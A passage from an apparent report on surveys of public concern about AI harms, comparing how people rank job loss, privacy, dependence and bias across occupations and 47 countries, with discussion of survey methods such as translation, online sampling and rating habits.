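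Claude inferred each person's occupation and worry from the same conversation, and nobody asked them directly whether their job was at risk. Someone who talks at length about work gives Claude more chances to identify both an occupation and a worry. A programmer may also mention job loss because programmers often discuss it, not because of anything that has happened in their own job.

The interviews also recorded how much AI had sped up each person's work, which is a more direct measure of experience. Among people whose work had not slowed down, worry about their own role rose steadily with the speedup. Someone who now finishes a day's work in an hour has good reason to wonder whether their employer still needs them full-time. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried. Some were artists and writers who found the tools too rigid for their own work but feared that competitors or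 clients would use them anyway.

Early-career workers were much more likely than senior ones to fear displacement, and in Gallup's August 2026 poll 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about obsolescence, against 19% of those aged 45 and over. Occupation alone can't explain the difference, because in Anthropic's labour market analysis the most exposed workers were somewhat older than average. Young people have more working years ahead and are less established, and the slowdown in hiring may already have affected some of them.

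These findings cover only worry about jobs. Exposed workers who fear for their jobs could also be more afraid of surveillance and misinformation, in which case job loss might not rank any higher for them than for less exposed workers, such as gardeners. Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people recorded both occupation and twenty harms, so it could show whether exposure changes how people rank the harms, but the published results don't include that comparison.

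### People who depend on AI fear dependence less

In a survey by Anthropic, people who worried about dependence on AI were less likely than others to say they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow. The share was roughly one in five among the 56% who worried about dependence and about one in three among the 44% who didn't.

About 11% of all respondents worried about dependence and would feel disrupted (0.56 × 1/5), and about 15% would feel disrupted but didn't worry (0.44 × 1/3). So about 43% of the people who seem to rely on AI most were worried about dependence, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Disruption is a poor measure of harm, because losing a dictionary would badly disrupt a translator who hadn't lost any skill, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show complacency.

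Seeing the harm in other people may matter more. In Anthropic's interviews, teachers and other educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average person to describe having witnessed cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students. In the survey of the public, only people in arts and design were more worried about dependence than educators were. Together, these findings only suggest a link, because teachers may have worried about dependence on chatbots before they read any machine-written essays.

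### Data breaches and the privacy paradox

A similar test for privacy would compare victims of data breaches with everyone else, but most victims don't know they are victims. In a 2021 study, Peter Mayer, Yixin Zou and colleagues showed 413 people which known breaches had included their email addresses. The participants had been unaware of 74% of the breaches they saw, and most didn't expect the breaches to affect their lives much. People who say in a survey that they have been victims will tend to be those who pay attention to the subject, and they might well have been more worried even if nobody had stolen their data.

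A breach that hits people regardless of their opinions avoids this problem. In 2012 hackers stole tax records from the state of South Carolina. Vyacheslav Mikhed and Michael Vogan, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared people whose records were stolen with people who had only heard about the theft in the news. Many of the victims quickly signed up for fraud protection, while the others hardly reacted. This is strong evidence that personal harm can matter more than news coverage, at least when the victim knows about the harm. But the study measured what people did rather than how they ranked their worries, and a stolen tax record is a more definite harm than an AI company's use of somebody's photographs.

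People who say they care about privacy usually do little to protect it, a mismatch known as the privacy paradox. In a study published in 2017, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker tested this with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the researchers offered pizza in return for friends' email addresses, students became much more willing to hand over real ones, including students who had said that privacy was important to them. A sceptic could conclude that survey answers about privacy don't reflect real concern, and that the high place of data misuse in Pew's list of AI concerns means little.

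The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that the privacy paradox doesn't exist. People who hand over a piece of data are judging one particular risk, while people answering a survey are saying how much they value privacy in general. People also often have no practical way to refuse, and can't tell what a company will do with their data years later. A 2017 review of 166 studies by Lemi Baruh and colleagues found that people who worried more about privacy shared slightly less and protected themselves slightly more. But worry about privacy did not predict whether people used social networks, which is where the paradox seems most real.

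The evidence on AI fits Solove's argument fairly well. Gallup found that some workers avoid AI because of data privacy, so their behaviour matches their worry. People can also use a product every day and still want a law that limits what its maker does with their data. Anthropic's heaviest users, who presumably tell chatbots a great deal, were less worried than the public about surveillance, but they wanted nearly the same regulation as everyone else across the eight areas of government action, including privacy.

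### Who worries about bias and surveillance

If people worry most about the risks that affect them, those who face discrimination in other parts of life should be the most worried about biased AI. This is hard to test because groups also differ in how risky they find almost everything. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated a wide range of environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Most of the difference came from about a third of the white men, who gave especially low ratings. These men tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative, and to trust institutions more.

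A racial gap in worry about AI could therefore reflect discrimination, general attitudes to risk, or something else that differs between the groups. In Gallup's 2023 poll, for example, 28% of non-white workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of white workers. But non-white workers were also more worried about being laid off (24% against 17%) and about having their hours cut, so the gap may have little to do with technology. The sample included only 150 non-white workers, so the margin of error on the nine-point gap is at least eight points.

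Surveys about surveillance and hiring address the question more directly. Pew found in 2019 that Black adults were more likely than white adults to believe the government was tracking most of what they did online or on their phones. Pew's 2023 report on hiring found that, among people who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, Black adults were more likely than other groups to think AI would make it worse. These findings are consistent with the idea that experiencing discrimination affects people's concerns, but neither survey compared Black respondents who had experienced discrimination with those who had not.

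The pattern is less regular for gender and politics. Among AI experts, women were far more worried about bias than men, but most differences between men and women in the general public were small. Belonging to a group that suffers discrimination probably doesn't explain the experts' gap by itself, since the gap should then appear among the public too. Female experts may have had direct experience of biased systems or a male-dominated profession. Conservatives were somewhat less worried about bias in the Clearer Thinking survey, but that may have more to do with how they see discrimination in general than with their own experience of AI.

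Experiencing discrimination can also make people view AI more favorably. Among all respondents in Pew's 2023 report who considered racial bias in hiring a problem, far more expected AI to reduce it than to worsen it. Like the UK respondents asked about welfare and loan decisions, they may have been comparing AI with human decision-makers.

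## How the ranking differs between countries

In the largest survey to ask people in many countries about the same list of AI harms, the ranking of concerns varies surprisingly little from one country to another. It should vary a good deal if AI use, job security and trust in government to control the technology determined what people fear about AI, because countries differ in all three.

### Thirteen harms in 47 countries

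Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research. The team recruited about 1,000 people in each country from online panels, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender and region. Respondents rated their concern about 13 harms on a five-point scale and said whether they had personally experienced or observed each one.

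The table gives the percentage of respondents who were at least moderately concerned and the percentage who had experienced or observed the harm. "Moderately concerned" is the middle answer on the scale.

| Harm | Concerned | Experienced or observed | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity risks, such as hacking | 85 | 44 | 41 |
| Loss of human interaction | 83 | 55 | 28 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 | 52 | 30 |
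| Deskilling and dependency | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 | 41 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 | 38 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Human rights undermined | 79 | 34 | 45 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Disadvantage from unequal access to AI | 76 | 40 | 36 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 | 35 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 | 37 |

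Job loss ranks seventh, but it is only five points behind first place. A cutoff this low narrows the gaps between items, as it did in Pew's 2024 survey. Only bias and environmental impact are clearly separated from the other harms.

The harms people have seen most often are not always the ones they fear most. Inaccurate outcomes rank second by experience and tenth by concern, while cybersecurity ranks sixth by experience and first by concern. The correlation between concern and experience is 0.62 across all 13 harms, but about 0.2 without bias and environmental impact, which are low on both. People may fear a harm less after experiencing a mild form of it, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a recipe. The word "observed" is also loose, since someone who has watched a television report about layoffs could reasonably say they had observed the harm.

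These figures average answers to four versions of the survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. The averages therefore don't describe worry about AI in general, and the UK survey of specific uses showed that the order of job loss and privacy can depend on the use. Comparisons between countries are safer, because people in every country got the same four versions.

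### Where job loss comes first

In almost every country, the top concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human interaction, and the lowest was either bias or environmental impact. Gillespie and colleagues name China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa as exceptions, where job loss came first or equal first. All five are among the 17 countries in the survey that the International Monetary Fund classifies as emerging economies. It classifies the other 30 as advanced.

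China, Egypt, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had the four lowest levels of concern about cybersecurity of all 47 countries, so job loss could rank first there without concern about it being unusually high. China also had the lowest average concern across all 13 harms, at 67%, compared with 87% in Greece. This explanation doesn't fit South Africa, the fifth country, where concern about cybersecurity was higher than in most countries.

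The top-ranked harm in a single country can also be due to sampling chance. If 20% of 1,000 respondents were concerned about one of two harms but not the other, the margin of error on the gap between the two would be 2.8 percentage points, and many of the gaps are smaller than that.

Average concern was almost the same in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%). But half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies.

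### Four more international surveys

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries. The polling firm Ipsos covered 32 countries in the 2026 edition of its annual AI Monitor. The London consultancy Public First published a poll of 15 countries in June 2026, and the European Commission's Eurobarometer series regularly surveys all 27 EU member states. The table compares the four surveys.

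| Survey | Sample | Question | Job loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 25 countries, about 33,000 people | National samples, mostly by phone or in person | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | No item | No item |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 32 countries | Mostly online panels | What will AI do to jobs, the economy and so on? | 35% expect AI to replace their own job within five years | Not ranked against jobs |
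| Public First, 15 countries, over 18,000 people | Method not given in news reports | Several, including fears about AI | Among the most common fears | Not among the leading fears reported |
| Eurobarometer, 27 countries | Normally random samples, interviewed in person | What holds you back from using AI? | Not in the top three | First, at 39% |

Only the Public First poll and the Eurobarometer come close to ranking concerns, and their results differ on privacy. GZERO Media (2026) reports that job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears in Public First's poll, and that many people described AI "taking control". The same respondents still cared about privacy, since more than three-quarters said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Anthropic's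 US survey showed a similar split, as privacy ranked higher among the areas for government action than surveillance did among the fears.

The Eurobarometer question favours privacy because it asked about barriers to using AI, and fear of job loss is a weak reason to avoid a chatbot. An accountant who expects AI to eliminate accountants may use it more in order to keep up, while someone afraid of leaking a client's tax records has good reason not to use it. In the survey, conducted in February and March 2026, privacy or data protection ranked first, followed by accuracy (36%) and ethical issues or misuse (32%) (European Commission, 2026).

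The order varies even within the EU. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that Belgians put accuracy first, at 40%, with privacy at 37%. With a typical national sample of about 1,000, that three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The newspaper also gives 37% for privacy across the EU, two points below the Commission's figure.

In an earlier Eurobarometer on AI at work, 84% of respondents wanted AI to be managed carefully to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). As with Zhang and Dafoe's question about careful management, such wide agreement gives little indication of where privacy ranks among people's concerns.

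### Richer countries and emerging ones

People in richer countries tend to be more negative about AI overall. In a Public First poll reported by GZERO Media, Americans and Canadians had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, the UK and Germany. People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive.

Pew's results fit this pattern only in part. South Korea, a rich country, had the lowest share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, at 16%. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. Brazil is therefore among the most worried countries in Pew's survey, although it was among the most hopeful in the other survey. Differences between the questions can explain some of this, because a person may expect AI to improve society and still be anxious about having it in daily life. Opinion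 could also have changed in the year between the surveys.

Public First found that worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially acute in advanced economies, but in the 47-country survey job loss ranked first only in emerging economies. These results are compatible because people can worry intensely about job loss and still worry more about several other risks. In the 47-country survey, concern about cybersecurity was higher in most advanced economies than in China or Nigeria.

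The pattern is even less clear when surveys ask people about their own jobs. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that only 22% of Britons expected AI to replace their job within five years, well below the 32-country average. In YouGov's comparison of Western countries, Britons and Australians were the most pessimistic about jobs in general, with 66% in each country expecting AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. But only 16% to 27% of workers in each country surveyed were worried about their current job, and on this question the English-speaking countries were spread more evenly through the list.

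S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) gives much higher figures. About half of adults with internet access in China and the United States agreed that AI *might* replace their job, as did two-thirds in South Korea and India. Agreeing that AI might replace a job only means thinking it possible, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from Ipsos. The South Korean figure is still high given how few people there told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI, so low general worry evidently doesn't rule out widespread doubts about one's own job.

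### Labour markets, regulators, AI use and the news

The countries where workers feel least secure in their jobs are not the ones that rank job loss first among their worries about AI. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey by the payroll company ADP in which only 5% of Japanese workers felt their jobs were secure, the lowest share of any country, while Nigerian workers were the most confident. Yet job loss came first or equal first in Nigeria and not in Japan. This counts against the simple explanation that insecure work drives fear of job loss, but doesn't refute it, because ADP asked about every threat to a job, not just AI. The 47-country survey gives the explanation some support, since 46% of people in emerging economies had experienced or observed job loss due to AI, compared with 34% in advanced ones. The exact gap is uncertain because nearly two-thirds of the countries are advanced, which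 makes these two figures hard to reconcile with the 42% reported for all countries.

Trust in regulators explains the differences somewhat better. Gillespie and colleagues found that more than 60% of people thought the existing rules and safeguards for AI were sufficient in only six countries: India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Four of the six put job loss first or equal first. People who trust the authorities to deal with hackers and data thieves may worry less about both. Job loss would then stay nearer the top, because laws on AI safety do little to prevent layoffs. That would also explain why concern about cybersecurity was so low in those four countries.

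However, India, the Emirates and South Africa don't fit. In South Africa, 52% thought the safeguards were sufficient. Many people can't have been judging the rules, because 83% of respondents across the 47 countries did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Some respondents in China, Egypt or Saudi Arabia may also have been reluctant to criticise their government in a survey.

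Trust in one's country to regulate AI may affect how much people worry about AI more than which harm worries them most. In Pew Research Center's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks, and Greece was among the most concerned countries in both the Pew and Melbourne surveys. But Pew also found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it, so enthusiasm could lead to trust rather than the reverse.

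AI use matches the ranking at least as well as trust does. All five countries where job loss came first or equal first are among the eight with the highest share of regular or occasional AI users, from 83% in South Africa to 92% in Nigeria. The other three are India, the United Arab Emirates and Costa Rica. This doesn't show that using AI makes people fear for jobs. In the United States, daily users worried less than other people about every harm on Anthropic's list. High-use countries also tend to have more trust in safeguards, and five countries are far too few to separate the effect of use from that of trust.

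News coverage is the hardest explanation to test, because few researchers have compared it with public opinion in several countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which only 10.4% compared countries and only 3.2% analysed news media.

The best indirect evidence comes from English-speaking countries, which share much of their news and entertainment. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries. Shared news could well make people gloomier about society without making them expect to lose their own jobs, which is roughly what YouGov found. But people in these countries also answer in the same language. If the English word "nervous" is milder than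 its usual translations, more people will say it describes them, and the English-speaking countries will look alike for that reason alone.

### Translation, missing people and rating habits

Survey teams check translations by back-translation. One translator translates the questions into, say, Korean, and another, working separately, translates them back into English so that the team can compare the two English versions. Gillespie and colleagues did this for every language. Back-translation detects a wrong meaning more reliably than a difference in strength. A Korean phrase may be correctly translated back as "to a moderate extent" and still sound weaker or stronger to Koreans than the English does to Australians.

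A pollster could measure the effect of language in a bilingual country such as Canada by randomly assigning people fluent in both languages to answer in English or French. Any reliable difference between the two groups would have to come from the language.

Online panels are less representative in poorer countries because more people there are offline, many of them in rural areas. In the Melbourne survey, 92% of Indian respondents used AI at least every few months. In Pew's survey of India, conducted face to face a few months later, only 14% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI. People can use a tool without having heard much about the technology, but a gap this large strongly suggests that the online respondents were not typical Indians. In the emerging economies where job loss ranked first, the ranking may therefore mainly reflect the views of people who are online. Pew's mix of methods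 has a drawback too, since people may answer an interviewer at the door differently from one on the phone.

Differences in how people use rating scales can also look like differences in worry. People in some countries readily agree with statements or choose extreme answers, while people in others prefer the middle. The Melbourne results may be an example. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people agreed that AI regulation was needed, and most also agreed that there was too much of it. In the Emirates, 57% agreed with the first statement and more than half with the second, so at least 7% must have agreed with both. They may have a habit of agreeing with statements, or they may want some regulation but less than there is now.

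Ranking the harms within each country removes the effect of people's tendency to give higher ratings, if it raises every item equally. The table shows the percentage of people worried about each harm in two invented countries. People in country B tend to give higher ratings, and 40% of them are online.

| Group | Misuse of data | Job loss | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country A, everyone | 60 | 50 | 40 |
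| Country B, online | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Country B, offline | 50 | 75 | 40 |
| Country B, everyone | 62 | 73 | 48 |

An online survey would find people in country B 20 points more worried than people in country A about every harm. Ranking the harms removes that difference, and misuse of data comes first in both countries. But the ranking for country B is wrong because the survey covers only 40% of the population, of whom 80% worry about misuse of data and 70% about job loss. Among the 60% it leaves out, 50% worry about misuse of data and 75% about job loss. In the whole population, job loss leads by 11 points, with 73% worried about it and 62% about misuse of data.

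Ranking doesn't correct a poor translation either. If a translator in country B had used a milder phrase for misuse of data, and this had lowered its figure among online respondents from 80% to 65%, job loss would have come first in the online survey. That would match the country as a whole, but only because the translation error had offset the error from surveying only people online.

Real rating habits also don't raise every item by the same 20 points. If people in one country always choose an answer one step higher on the scale than they would elsewhere, this has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by one step, which can change the order of the harms.

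Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of these problems if the questions and sampling stay the same. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the new survey, concern about AI's risks had risen in nine of them and fallen in none. It rose from 67% to 85% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 79% in Germany. Translation and national rating habits are unlikely to explain these increases, but the figures cover AI's risks as a whole, so they do not show whether job loss or privacy moved up the ranking.
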